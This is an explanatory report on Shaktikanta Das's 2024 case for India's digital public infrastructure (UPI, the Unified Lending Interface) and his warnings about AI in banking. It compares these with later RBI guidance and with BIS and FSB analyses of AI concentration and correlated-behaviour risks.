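# Shaktikanta Das on fintech and AI risk in finance, compared with other financial regulators in 2024

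## Das's case for public digital infrastructure and fintech

Shaktikanta Das was governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), India's central bank, from 12 December 2018 to 10 December 2024, after a long career in the civil service, much of it in the finance ministry. The RBI sets interest rates and regulates payment systems. It also writes the rules for commercial and cooperative banks, non-bank lenders and the companies that hold credit records, as its *Annual Report* (2026) describes. Its governor therefore both sponsors the systems that India's financial technology firms, or fintechs, build on and supervises many of those firms.

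In 2024, the last year of his term, Das promoted public digital systems for payments and lending while warning banks about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Officials elsewhere were considering the same technologies. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, is owned by central banks, provides them with banking services and serves as a centre for their joint research. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), also in Basel, coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and some other economies. It can recommend rules but cannot impose them. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, supervises banks and insurers and oversees the stability of the financial system.

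### A public base for private services

Das made his fullest case for digital public infrastructure (DPI) in *Digital public infrastructure and emerging technologies* (Das, 2024), delivered in Bengaluru on 26 August 2024 at a conference for the RBI's 90th year. He used the term for basic technology systems, built mainly in the public sector, that are open to users and other developers. In the Indian model he described, the public sector builds and runs the base, and private firms compete to offer services on top of it. For example, private payment apps all move money over the same system.

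Das gave two reasons for the public sector to build this infrastructure. Private investors tend to avoid infrastructure with uncertain returns, and a firm that did build such a system might not let its rivals connect to it. The second reason is stronger, because private companies have funded national payment systems, including M-Pesa in Kenya and Alipay in China, but both ran for years as largely closed networks.

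The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the instant payment system at the centre of Das's case, is not purely public. It belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a company that banks set up under the RBI's guidance. UPI fits his argument because it is interoperable, meaning a customer of one bank can use any participating app to pay a customer of another.

UPI rests on what Indians call the JAM trinity of Jan Dhan, Aadhaar and mobile. Jan Dhan is a government scheme of basic bank accounts with no minimum balance, and people had opened more than half a billion of them. Over 67 per cent of the beneficiaries lived in rural or semi-urban areas, and over 55 per cent were women. Aadhaar is a biometric identity system, and Das put the count at around 1.4 billion numbers, close to the whole population. India also had about 0.9 billion mobile internet users. Das concluded that India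 had reached in under a decade a level of financial inclusion that would otherwise have taken several decades. His figures for identities issued and accounts opened support the claim about access, but they don't show how many of the accounts are in use.

UPI provides better evidence of actual use. It handled 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion in November 2026, 21 per cent more payments than a year earlier, according to the news agency IANS in *Festive cheer* (2026). In the first half of the year, UPI carried 86.7 per cent of all payment transactions in India but only 9.6 per cent of their value, according to RBI data reported by IANS in *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The average payment was ₹1,297. Large transfers mostly go through a separate RBI system, so a failure of UPI would affect shops and households long before it stopped banks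 from settling large sums with each other.

Das's "new trinity" was JAM, UPI and the Unified Lending Interface (ULI), which he expected to do for lending what UPI had done for payments. People would have an identity and an account, then a way to pay, then a way to borrow.

Das was more cautious about central bank digital currencies. In the same speech, he said the RBI's digital rupee trial had over 5 million users, but he advised central banks against rushing to introduce such currencies before they understood the effects on users, monetary policy and the financial system.

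### One farm loan through the Unified Lending Interface

Much of what a lender wants to know about a small borrower is already digital, but state governments, banks, identity agencies and dairy cooperatives each keep their part in a separate system. ULI is a platform to connect these systems. The Reserve Bank of India (2023) announced it as the Public Tech Platform for Frictionless Credit and assigned a subsidiary, the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, to build it. The pilot began on 17 August 2023. Das gave the platform its present name in the Bengaluru speech.

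Suppose a farmer in Karnataka wants to borrow ₹150,000 on a Kisan Credit Card, a credit line for seed, fertiliser and other farming costs. This is within the pilot's limit of ₹160,000 per borrower for such loans, set in the Reserve Bank of India's 2023 release. The farmer applies to a bank and agrees to let it fetch particular records. The bank checks the farmer's identity through Aadhaar, then requests the records through ULI.

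The bank can receive several kinds of record. The state government's land registry supplies the entry for the farmer's plot, and a transliteration service can put it into a script the bank's staff read. Satellite data show the land. If the farmer also keeps cows, a dairy cooperative may supply a record of milk deliveries, which is a fair guide to regular income. Bank statements arrive through an account aggregator, a company licensed by the RBI to pass financial data between institutions with the customer's consent.

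All of this travels through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed formats in which one computer system requests data from another. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub describes the design as "plug and play" because a lender connects once to the platform rather than separately to each source. The Reserve Bank of India counted 117 lenders and 134 data services on ULI at the end of March 2026. Linking every lender directly to every service would take 15,678 connections, compared with 251 through a common platform. No lender needs every service, so the real reduction is smaller, but it matters most to a small cooperative bank that could never have afforded the individual links.

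ULI supplies the data, but the bank decides whether to lend under its own credit rules and bears the loss if the farmer does not repay. In the same address, Das urged caution about using AI at this step. If the bank approves the loan, the farmer signs electronically through Aadhaar and the bank pays out the money.

According to the Indian research institute IMPRI, a Kisan Credit Card loan conventionally takes four to six weeks to process, but several digital versions have cut this to under an hour, or by some accounts to about ten minutes. The faster times are for favourable cases, where the borrower's records are digital and in order.

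Many farmers have no such records. The pilot started with land records from five states, and by December 2025 it had records from eight of India's 28 states (Panda, 2025, *Lenders onboarded on RBI's ULI platform rise to 64*). In July 2026 the central government's land department and the Innovation Hub were still discussing how to link land records to ULI more fully. The discussions included a flag on mortgaged plots to prevent people from borrowing twice against the same land (IANS, 2026, *Govt explores integrating land records with Unified Lending Interface*).

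Better registries would not help tenant farmers, who have no land title to show. Das raised their case in Bengaluru when he discussed the digital rupee. Ten days earlier, State Bank of India had begun a pilot in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh that lent tenant farmers money programmed to be spent only on farm inputs. This restriction gave the bank the assurance that a land title would otherwise have provided.

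ULI had 36 lenders in December 2024, 64 a year later and 117 by March 2026. The loans it supports include farm credit, small-business loans, and dairy, gold, vehicle, housing, pension and personal loans (Kawale, 2026). The pilot began with only Kisan Credit Cards, dairy loans, unsecured business loans, personal loans and home loans.

There is less data on the lending itself. By the end of 2024, the RBI had counted more than 600,000 loans worth around ₹270 billion. The average was about ₹450,000, well above the size of a small farm loan. By April 2025 the total had passed 1.4 million loans and ₹650 billion, according to an RBI deputy governor quoted in *ULI facilitated over 1.4 mn loans worth ₹65K cr, says RBI* (Bera, 2025). The RBI's December 2025 report on banking gave no newer total, as Panda pointed out. The RBI's annual report of May 2026 counted 96 million API calls, but these are requests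 for data and don't show how many loans were made.

The older account aggregator network supported an estimated 36.8 million loans worth ₹3.82 trillion in the financial year to March 2026, or 8.4 per cent by value of lending to individuals and small businesses, according to a report covered in IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem drives Rs 3.82 lakh crore loans in FY26* (2026). Sharing data by consent has clearly caught on in Indian lending. The evidence that ULI is transforming lending, as Das predicted, is much weaker. In September 2026 another deputy governor, Rohit Jain, was still urging banks in Jammu and Kashmir to process more loans through ULI, according to IANS's *RBI Dy Guv reviews banking in J&K* (2026).

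### Two speeches to the fintech industry

Two days after speaking in Bengaluru, Das addressed the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, the industry's main annual gathering. India by then had about 11,000 fintechs, which had attracted about $6 billion of investment in two years. *FinTech Innovations for India @100* (Das, 2024) proposed five priorities for the period up to 2047, the centenary of independence: digital financial inclusion, more DPI, consumer protection and cybersecurity, sustainable finance, and international cooperation.

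The first two continued the argument Das had made in Bengaluru. He cited the RBI's own financial inclusion index as evidence of progress, since it had risen from 53.9 in March 2021 to 64.2 in March 2024. International cooperation mainly meant taking UPI abroad, and shops in France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already accepted it. Sustainable finance covered green bonds and deposits.

On consumer protection, Das asked lenders for transparent products and fair algorithmic decisions, and criticised "dark patterns", website designs that trick customers with hidden charges or misleading buttons. He treated cybersecurity as a matter of stability for the whole financial system because more and more transactions were moving online.

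Das spoke of balancing innovation and prudence in regulation. He mentioned rules the RBI had already issued on digital lending, IT outsourcing and payment companies' cyber defences. He also called self-regulation a preferred way to strike that balance. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that passes the regulator's expectations on to its members and advises the regulator on rules that would work in practice. A year earlier, Das had asked the industry to set up at least one by the 2024 festival. Of the three bodies that had applied, the RBI had recognised one, returned another's application with permission to resubmit, and was still examining the third's.

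Das gave his other speech to the festival, a brief one, on 30 August, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi in the audience. In that speech, *Address at the Global Fintech Fest (GFF), 2024*, Das (2024) summed up the policy as "innovation with prudence". He repeated that RBI officials had held about 750 bilateral interactions and 50 structured meetings with fintechs in the past year, and offered this as proof that the regulator consulted before it wrote rules.

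The recognised body, the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE), now publishes data on its sector. It found that borrowers were 90 days or more behind on 1.4 per cent of digital non-bank lenders' personal loans in June 2026, according to IANS's *India's digital NBFC personal loan book grows 28 pc* (2026). The figure is reassuring, but it comes from the industry's own association. Das's successor, Sanjay Malhotra, has taken the same position as Das. The Free Press Journal's *Fintech has put India at forefront of digital innovation* reports that he told the 2026 festival the RBI had encouraged self-regulation and "responsible innovation". He also told fintechs to treat customer data as a fiduciary responsibility, not a business asset, as Business Standard reported in *Fintech should treat data as a fiduciary responsibility* (2026).

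### The action against Paytm Payments Bank

Seven months before the Mumbai speeches, the RBI had shown how much weight it gave to prudence by restricting Paytm Payments Bank. The bank was an affiliate of Paytm, one of India's best-known fintechs, whose app relied on it. Its licence allowed it to take small deposits but not to lend. In March 2022 the RBI ordered the bank to stop taking on new customers. On 31 January 2024, citing external auditors' findings of persistent non-compliance, it barred the bank from accepting further deposits or top-ups after the end of February, a deadline it later moved to 15 March. Customers could still withdraw or spend the money they had.

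Das defended the order at a press conference on 8 February. He said the RBI first tries to settle such matters with the firm and restricts its business when that fails. He also said the problem lay with one institution and did not threaten the financial system.

Few companies had done more than Paytm to popularize digital payments, but the RBI still closed down most of its bank's business, though the app survived. The RBI asked the NPCI to consider letting Paytm's parent company stay on UPI through other banks, with four or five of them sharing the traffic to limit concentration risk. The NPCI approved this in March 2024, with four banks. Interoperability had the benefit Das claimed for it, since the RBI could act against the bank without taking the app away from the public.

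The case is a limited test of Das's support for fintech, because the RBI was using ordinary powers over a licensed bank. It offers little evidence of how hard the RBI would press a company that only runs an app.

### Two apps on an open system

Paytm was also the third-largest app on UPI, far behind the top two, whose dominance is the main objection to Das's account. He argued in Bengaluru that DPI preserves competition through interoperability. UPI is open to everyone, yet in October 2026 PhonePe, which belongs to the Walmart group, handled 45.1 per cent of its payments and Google Pay handled 31.9 per cent, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026).

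In November 2020 the NPCI announced that no app could carry more than 30 per cent of UPI's volume, measured over a rolling three-month period. An app at the limit would have to stop signing up new users, but its existing users could carry on as before. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. The NPCI has since extended the deadline twice, by two years each time, to 31 December 2026. People aware of the matter told Business Standard that a third, shorter extension was likely, but that the NPCI had made no decision.

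The delay is partly due to small apps' low revenue. Merchants pay no fee on ordinary UPI payments, so these apps earn little from winning customers and have little to spend on finding more. In September 2026 a steering committee set a merchant fee of 0.4 per cent on UPI purchases above ₹2,000, which Business Standard's *Next phase for UPI* (2026) welcomed as modest. Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026) reported an objection from the opposition politician Randeep Surjewala, who said the government should have charged the dominant foreign companies an annual fee for taking part. VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026) reported that by 8 October the government was considering a delay of a few months. At the end of November the fee had still not taken effect.

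The market has become slightly less concentrated without the cap. The two leaders' combined share fell from 85.1 per cent in October 2024 to 77 per cent two years later. Google Pay accounted for most of that fall, and at the same pace its share would drop below 30 per cent within a year. PhonePe's share fell by only 2.6 percentage points over the two years and would take more than a decade to reach that level.

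PhonePe's founders deny that there is much to fix. Sameer Nigam, the chief executive, argues that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that nothing stops a rival from signing them up. Rahul Chari, the chief technology officer, called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem", because a user can replace one app with another. He is partly right. The money sits in the customer's bank, not the app, so PhonePe's failure would not destroy anyone's savings. But it would interrupt roughly 370 million payments a day at November's volume. The other apps would have to take on that load at once, and some users would not already have a second app installed.

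The NPCI did not answer Business Standard's questions about the deadline. It has kept the cap since 2020, which suggests that it still regards the concentration as a risk, but it has never made the two largest apps comply.

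## Das's warnings about AI in banking, and what the RBI did next

### AI in the loan decision

Das also discussed AI in the Bengaluru address where he made his case for DPI. He said banks already used AI for chatbots, fraud alerts and credit models, and he expected it to make DPI more capable. He borrowed the phrase "Digital Public Intelligence" from a task force set up under India's G20 presidency, which had predicted that AI and DPI would merge. Lenders would get lower compliance costs and better tools against fraud, and regulators could monitor the system in real time.

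He was more guarded about adopting AI for critical decisions such as loan approval, where he said regulated firms should take care. AI could assist, but lenders had to understand their models and answer for the outcomes. He also asked for explainability, the ability to say why a model produced a given result, and told institutions to set out clearly who was liable.

Suppose the bank's model turns down the Karnataka farmer because a satellite image shows a bare field, though the farmer harvested the crop only a week earlier. An officer can correct the mistake in minutes if the bank can trace the refusal to the image, but nobody will know about it if the model gives only a score. Liability matters most when an outside software company supplies the model, since the bank, the software company and the supplier of the image can each blame the others. Das wanted institutions to settle liability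 in advance, but he did not say how they should divide the loss.

Das had already warned about automated lending in November 2023, when he told banks and non-bank lenders at a bankers' conference not to rely solely on preset algorithms and to keep testing and recalibrating their models. He was worried then about bad loans, because gaps in a model's information could lead lenders to lower their standards without noticing. Only days earlier, the RBI had made banks hold more capital against unsecured consumer loans. By August 2024, Das had also raised concerns about bias, privacy and explainability.

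His tone also varied with the audience. Two days after speaking in Bengaluru, he told the fintech industry in Mumbai that AI was "poised to revolutionise financial services" and that machine learning in credit scoring could widen access to loans, according to Rediff's *RBI Governor Advocates for Trustworthy AI in Finance*. He then mentioned the need to understand the risks.

The RBI had already proposed detailed rules in a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), published on 5 August, three weeks before the Bengaluru address. The draft covered any quantitative method used in credit decisions, from choosing borrowers to pricing loans, though it did not mention AI. Model outcomes would have to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable". A committee of the lender's board would have to approve each model, and people independent of its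 developers would have to test it before use and at least once a year. Lenders would remain accountable for models they bought from others, and the RBI could examine any model itself or send outside experts.

### Risks to the whole financial system

In Bengaluru, Das mostly discussed what AI might do to a bank and its customers. He turned to AI's possible effects on the financial system in a speech in New Delhi on 14 October 2024. *Central banking at crossroads* (Das, 2024) is a long speech about monetary policy, public debt, financial stability and cross-border payments, with one paragraph on AI.

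Das began by warning that if a few technology companies dominate the market, a failure at one of them could cascade across the financial sector. For example, thirty banks might use the same company's model to screen payments for fraud. A small fault in an update could make the model flag ordinary payments as suspicious, and all thirty banks would then have to either block their customers' payments or let them through unchecked at the same time. Customers could not avoid the problem by switching from one of these banks to another.

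That July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had caused a similar problem without AI, crashing millions of Windows computers around the world. The RBI reported only minor disruption at ten Indian banks and non-bank lenders. The effect was small partly because few Indian institutions used the product. This supports Das's point, since the damage in each country depended on how many firms had bought from the same supplier.

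Das also said that AI makes institutions more vulnerable to cyberattacks and data breaches, though he did not say how. Two years later, his successor, Malhotra (2026), explained in *Winning in the AI Era* that attackers can poison the data a model learns from, or design a transaction that a fraud detector will fail to flag. He also warned that banks would be tempted to feed their models more customer data than they need and to keep it for too long. A breach at a bank that does this could expose more data.

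Das's last concern was opacity. In Bengaluru he had treated this as a problem of explaining results, but in New Delhi he said that algorithms auditors cannot interpret could have unpredictable consequences in the markets. He did not say how this would happen, but it could happen through lending against securities. A bank's model might suddenly cut the amount the bank will lend against a certain bond, forcing borrowers to sell the bond to repay. If nobody at the bank can tell whether the cut reflects a real danger or a misreading of the data, nobody knows whether to overrule the model, and the selling continues in the meantime.

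Das left it to banks and other financial institutions to guard against these risks. That is reasonable for cybersecurity and for opaque models, which a bank can test or decline to use. It works less well for concentration, because a bank can line up a second supplier but cannot see how many competitors have chosen the same backup. Only a supervisor with information from all of them can see that, and in New Delhi Das announced no plan to collect it.

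He also left out correlated behaviour, in which many firms lend, price or trade alike because they use similar models or data. This can do harm even if no supplier fails, because models that all work as designed can still lead firms to sell the same asset at the same time. The FSB listed correlated behaviour separately the following month.

Das (2024) never mentioned AI in *Global Financial Stability; Risks and Opportunities*, a speech he gave in Singapore on 13 September. He warned of "band-wagon effects" in market sell-offs, but he was talking about overpriced assets. His silence on AI is a little surprising, since the organiser, the Bretton Woods Committee, put it first among the technologies listed in *Leveraging Technology for Growth and Stability* (2024). The stability risks he listed were stretched asset prices, the strong dollar, non-bank finance, private credit and commercial property.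 He also mentioned the July computer outage, as a sign of how quickly trouble can spread. Judging by the space he gave each subject, AI worried him much less than these older risks in the autumn of 2024.

### Rumours and bank runs

In New Delhi Das also warned about social media. Rumours now spread quickly among people who can move their money in seconds, so a false story can drain a bank of cash before the bank has responded. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash or in assets it can sell at once. If withdrawals exceed that, it may have to sell other assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a good reason to withdraw their money too. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in the United States tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, although that bank also had real losses.

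Das told banks to watch social media and hold more liquid assets. In this speech he did not blame AI for the rumours, but he had warned in Bengaluru that people could misuse it to spread misinformation, damaging banks and digital public infrastructure.

This is the only one of these warnings for which the RBI had already proposed a numerical requirement. Its liquidity rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. In July 2024 it proposed that banks assume an extra 5 per cent outflow on retail deposits that customers can move by internet or mobile phone. After banks objected to the cost, the RBI set the figure at 2.5 per cent in April 2025, effective from April 2026.

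### Does ULI encourage the lending Das warned about?

Das's support for ULI is in tension with his caution about AI in loan approval, because ULI supplies lenders with the kind of standardised data that automated models need. As ULI delivers records faster, the human decision accounts for more of the time it takes to approve a loan.

Das's answer was that AI may assist, but the institution stays responsible for the decision. This works formally, since a bank can have a model score a farmer's loan application and an officer approve it. The Unified Lending Interface (ULI) may also make decisions easier to explain, because an officer can check a land registry entry more easily than a score based on phone use.

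Cost is a weaker objection than it seems. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 36.8 million loans that account aggregators supported in a year would take about 6,000 full-time officers, and a banking system of India's size could afford them.

Making sure that the officer really decides is harder. Someone who sees a hundred sound recommendations in a row will probably accept the next one without much thought, which is known as automation bias. Models also often sort applications before any person looks at them. If the officer reads only the files the model ranked highest, the model has in practice rejected the rest, even though the bank calls it an aid.

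Murmu (2026), a deputy governor, addressed this problem in August 2026 in *A Vision for Responsible AI, Resilient Banking*. He said that a review held after the important choices have been made cannot undo them. He accepted that machines would sometimes decide: "A machine may reach the decision; a person must own it." In his view, a customer whom a bank refuses should be able to reach someone with the authority to look again, and should know when they are dealing with an automated system. This is more permissive than Das's position but easier to enforce, because a supervisor can much more easily check whether a bank has named someone to hear the farmer's appeal than whether an officer thought about a decision before approving it.

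Das's distinction also doesn't address the risk from shared data. Murmu warned that when several institutions rely on the same data sources or infrastructure, one error can affect them all. His description fits ULI, though he did not name it. If a state's land registry wrongly records a plot as disputed, every lender that uses the record may refuse the same farmer, whether or not the lender uses AI. Das feared dependence on a few private technology companies, but he did not apply that reasoning to public platforms.

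There is also some doubt about who benefits. First-time borrowers' share of new business lending fell from 52 per cent in 2022–23 to 42 per cent in 2025–26, according to figures Murmu cited from a credit bureau and a development bank. Total business credit grew 14 per cent in 2025–26. Murmu concluded that data and technology might be improving service for existing customers faster than they are improving access for new ones. The figures do not isolate the effect of ULI or AI, and the share could have fallen because existing customers borrowed more often. But a falling share is not what one would expect if richer data were already opening up credit to people without a borrowing record.

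### The FREE-AI committee

On 6 December 2024, in his last monetary policy announcement, Das said that the RBI would set up a committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, or FREE-AI. The RBI appointed the committee at the end of the month, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Das became Principal Secretary-2 to Prime Minister Narendra Modi in February 2025, so others have carried out the policy he began.

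The committee published its report on 13 August 2025, with seven principles, which it called sutras, and 26 recommendations. It wanted shared data and computing facilities so that smaller institutions could develop AI, and a sandbox where firms could test it. Each institution would need a board-approved AI policy and would have to report AI incidents. The committee also recommended leniency for a firm's first error if the firm had proper safeguards, arguing that fear of punishment would discourage useful experiments.

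One of the sutras is "innovation over restraint", a noticeable shift from Das's "innovation with prudence". Sankar (2025), another deputy governor, presented it alongside fairness and accountability in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. His position on accountability, that "AI can inform decisions, but it cannot own them", is almost unchanged from Das's.

Sankar also warned of the risk that Das had left out: widely used AI trading models could produce herding and amplify volatility. In April 2026, Deputy Governor Swaminathan (2026) made a similar point about lending in *AI in finance*. Swaminathan said that poor judgement in one branch used to affect a limited number of accounts, while a flawed model can affect millions of customers, and that institutions that share models, data or vendors will share the flaw.

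Indian banks were mostly using AI for less consequential work. According to Panda's *Benefits of AI should not overshadow prudent risk management*, RBI surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that more than three-quarters of banks had customer service chatbots. Chatbots can annoy or mislead customers, but they do not usually decide who gets a loan.

### Malhotra's change of emphasis

Malhotra gave his fullest statement on AI on 11 August 2026, at the same annual bankers' conference where Das had warned about algorithms in 2023. He told the banks that they must not hold back from AI, and said the RBI regarded it as something to harness responsibly "and not merely as a risk to be contained".

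Malhotra differed most clearly from Das on lending. Das had used loan approval as his example of where to be careful with AI. Malhotra put credit first among five reasons to adopt it, because models using data on cash flows, tax filings and utility payments could assess people with no borrowing history at a much lower cost per loan. He thought AI built on India's public systems could make financial judgements instant, as UPI had done for payments.

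He kept all of Das's main warnings and added detail. His seven risks included opacity, bias, privacy, cyberattacks and dependence on vendors. He listed herding alongside concentration, and said the RBI watched with particular care for trading models that might act together in a stressed market. He considered the erosion of human judgement perhaps the most important risk, and said a bank could never tell a customer or the RBI that "the model decided".

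Malhotra was also more specific than Das about what banks should do. They should list every AI system they use, including those hidden inside vendors' products, and test their own systems with simulated attacks before deployment. Contracts with vendors should include a right to audit and a workable way to leave. Most Indian banks will buy AI rather than build it, so these terms may matter more than any principle about model design.

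The RBI has also become a supplier of AI. Its Innovation Hub built MuleHunter.ai, which looks for mule accounts, the bank accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Sankar said in October 2025 that about 20 commercial banks were using it and that it raised fewer false alarms than older systems based on fixed rules. A shared detector can spot patterns that no single bank would see, but it also makes many banks depend on the same system, which is the kind of risk Das warned about. A mistake in it could freeze innocent customers' accounts at many banks at once.

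### From a draft on credit to guidance on all models

The draft rules of August 2024 never took effect. They would have repealed a chapter on credit risk models in an RBI guidance note from 2002, but that chapter was still in place in December 2026. The RBI replaced the draft with a much broader one, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which it released on 24 June 2026 and issued in final form on 3 December.

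The new guidance covers every model that a regulated institution uses, not only those for credit. The June draft counted even a spreadsheet as a model if a lender used it to set interest rates. Under the guidance, lenders should sort their models by risk, and the board's risk committee should approve those in the riskiest tier. Lenders should also validate models from outside suppliers themselves, whatever assurances they are given.

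The RBI has relaxed its position on explainability. The 2024 draft required that every credit model's outcomes be explainable. The June 2026 draft asked for explanations only "to the extent required for the business process", with a higher standard for important decisions. Lenders could still use a model that couldn't be fully explained if they added controls, such as checking its outputs against other evidence or restricting its use. This concession is realistic, because the stricter rule would have excluded many of the most capable models. It also means that the farmer might be refused a loan on the basis of a well-tested model and get only a partial explanation.

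The 2026 document is also softer in legal form. It is guidance on what lenders "should" do, whereas the 2024 draft was an instruction under banking law on what they "shall" do. A bank would still be unwise to ignore its supervisor's written expectations.

The requirements for human control are stricter. The June draft required institutions to be able to shut down any AI model at once if it produces harmful results, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). It also provided for telling customers when AI drives a financial decision, as the DSCI (2026), an Indian data security body, noted. Under the final guidance, people should be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI systems, and reviews should address automation bias and decision fatigue, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). These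 provisions come closer than anything Das proposed to dealing with officers who approve whatever the model suggests.

Das's warning about concentration remains the least settled. The June draft told each lender to consider the risk of depending on a limited number of AI providers, including the risk that a provider's update changes how a model behaves, but it still leaves each bank to judge its own exposure. If the RBI collects and compares the model inventories, it could work out how many banks depend on the same supplier. According to EconoTimes, the RBI has said that further requirements for AI may follow, but it has given no date.

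## The Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board

In June 2024, almost four months before Das's New Delhi speech, the BIS covered correlated behaviour and why a few suppliers come to dominate AI. The FSB examined both in more detail a month after the speech. Das did not explain the suppliers' dominance or mention correlated behaviour.

### Central banks as observers and users

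*Artificial intelligence and the economy*, a chapter of the BIS's annual economic report published on 25 June 2024, said that central banks urgently needed to "raise their game", both as observers of AI's effects and as users of the technology.

As observers, central banks have to work out how AI affects prices as well as banks. AI lets firms produce more, which tends to lower inflation, but households that expect to become richer may spend more immediately and push prices up. The BIS thought lower inflation was more likely at first, because earlier technologies of this kind had that effect. Large online retailers also use algorithms to change their prices often, so a jump in fuel costs may raise those prices sooner than it used to.

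Central banks can use AI models to analyse company reports, job adverts and payments data, and so gauge the state of the economy before official statistics arrive. The BIS was more doubtful about using AI alone to foresee crises. Crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has few examples to learn from. Synthetic data are unlikely to make up for this shortage, because nobody understands how crises arise well enough to simulate them.

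A central bank that buys a model pays less at first, but it knows less about how the model works and depends on a few suppliers. Building one takes expensive computers and specialists, who are often hard to attract on public salaries. The BIS recommended that central banks share data, code and trained models, which would help the smaller ones most. But central banks that monitor markets with the same model could all miss the same danger.

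### Borrowers with poor scores and good prospects

The BIS argued for AI in lending much as Malhotra did two years later, though it also considered data on applicants' education and shopping habits. It cited research in which data from outside ordinary credit scores significantly improved predictions of default, especially for people those scores serve badly. With such data, lenders can find what the BIS called "invisible primes", reliable borrowers with poor scores.

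Some of the evidence on inclusion is unfavourable. The BIS also cited a study of American mortgages which found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to get lower interest rates under machine learning models. Alternative data can also reveal characteristics that a lender is not allowed to use, such as when a shopping history reveals someone's gender. A model can therefore predict repayment better overall and still widen the gap between groups. ULI's land and milk records are more closely related to a borrower's income than a shopping history is.

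### Data gravity and shared algorithms

The BIS used the term "data gravity" to explain why a few companies tend to dominate AI. Building data centres, hiring staff and cleaning data are expensive at first, but each extra unit of data then costs almost nothing. A company with more data can train a better tool, which attracts more customers, who generate more data by using it. A rival with equally good engineers struggles to catch up because it lacks the customers to supply the data.

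Banks have good reasons to choose the same supplier. A fraud-detection company that serves forty banks will probably see a new type of fraud sooner than one that serves four, so the next bank to choose a supplier will prefer the larger one. This choice protects each bank's customers better but makes the banking system more dependent on one company.

The BIS also warned about many firms using the same few algorithms. Imagine that most banks in a country use the same algorithm to decide whether to lend to each other overnight. After bad news about one bank, the algorithm rates it as riskier, and all the others stop lending to it within minutes. That bank then has to raise cash by selling bonds at whatever price it can get (a fire sale). The sale lowers the bonds' price, so other banks that own them look weaker, and the algorithm rates those banks as riskier too.

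Human lenders can also panic, but some would probably have disagreed or waited until the next day. The BIS was concerned about the combination of shared algorithms, machines that operate far faster than humans can, and their growing ability to act without human approval.

### Project Aurora and the Finternet

Banks can also gain from sharing data, as the BIS's Innovation Hub found in Project Aurora, an experiment on detecting money laundering. A launderer can pass money through accounts at several banks so that each bank sees only a few ordinary-looking payments. Project Aurora used an artificial set of payments that included laundering schemes. It trained several models on examples marked as laundering, then tested them on payments they had not seen. It compared the results when each bank's data stayed separate, when banks in one country pooled their data, and when banks pooled data across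 borders.

The machine learning models beat the fixed rules that most countries rely on, and they did especially well with pooled data. The best were graph neural networks, which examine both individual payments and the links between accounts. On this evidence, a shared detector such as the RBI's MuleHunter.ai would gain most if banks pooled their data as well as their software.

Because the data are artificial, the researchers know exactly which payments are criminal and can check the detector's results against them. But real launderers would adapt to the detector, and banks would need a lawful way to share customer data. Aurora is therefore better evidence that pooling data helps than of how much it would help in practice.

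The chapter's closest link to India is its support for the "Finternet", a proposed network of connected financial systems modelled on the internet. People and businesses could move money and other assets between systems as easily as they send email between providers. The proposal relies on tokenisation (recording an asset as a digital entry that software can transfer) and on shared ledgers where payment and delivery can happen in a single step. The BIS was already working with private firms and seven central banks on one such platform for cross-border payments, Project Agorá. It worried that the benefits would disappear if countries built platforms that didn't connect, and offered the Finternet as a model for connecting them.

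The BIS credited the idea of the Finternet to a 2024 paper by Agustín Carstens, then its general manager, and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys and the first chairman of the authority that built Aadhaar. Das praised UPI for letting competing firms serve customers over connected systems, and the Finternet extends that principle to assets in general. But the BIS's support does not independently confirm the Indian model, since the idea came from the BIS's own general manager and one of the people who built India's digital public infrastructure.

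### Chips, cloud services and models

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 November 2024, updated the board's 2017 assessment. It identified four vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk: dependence on a few outside suppliers, market correlations, cyberattacks, and model risk, including poor data and weak governance.

The FSB described how banks depend on outside suppliers for chips, cloud services and models. A bank that wants to train or adapt its own AI needs specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a few firms dominate their design and manufacture. Many banks rent the chips from a cloud company instead, and that market is also highly concentrated. The big cloud companies often supply models too, because training a large language model from scratch costs more than most banks can afford.

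If a bank buys fraud detection from one firm and customer service software from another, both products may run on the same cloud, so the bank can depend on a company it has never dealt with. The FSB considered chips the biggest source of concentration risk, while model training was the most competitive part of the supply chain.

More chip makers would lower prices and ease shortages. Open models, which anyone can download, let a bank avoid relying on one model company. A bank that runs them on its own chips can also avoid the cloud, and one large institution told the FSB that it already ran small language models this way. Two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open, up from a third in 2021. More efficient designs could also help smaller companies compete. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computing needed in the standard design, but only doubles it in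 a newer design called Mamba.

Other factors could increase concentration among AI providers. Large technology companies were investing heavily in the leading AI developers, and a bank that has built its systems around one model may find it expensive to switch. The FSB thought some concentration was hard to avoid because AI services benefit from scale. It also noted that open models could increase some cyber risks.

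How much this matters depends on what banks use AI for and how easily they could replace it. The FSB was particularly interested in coding assistants. If many banks write software with the same assistant, it could introduce the same flaw into their payment and loan systems, even those that don't use AI.

### When similar models act together

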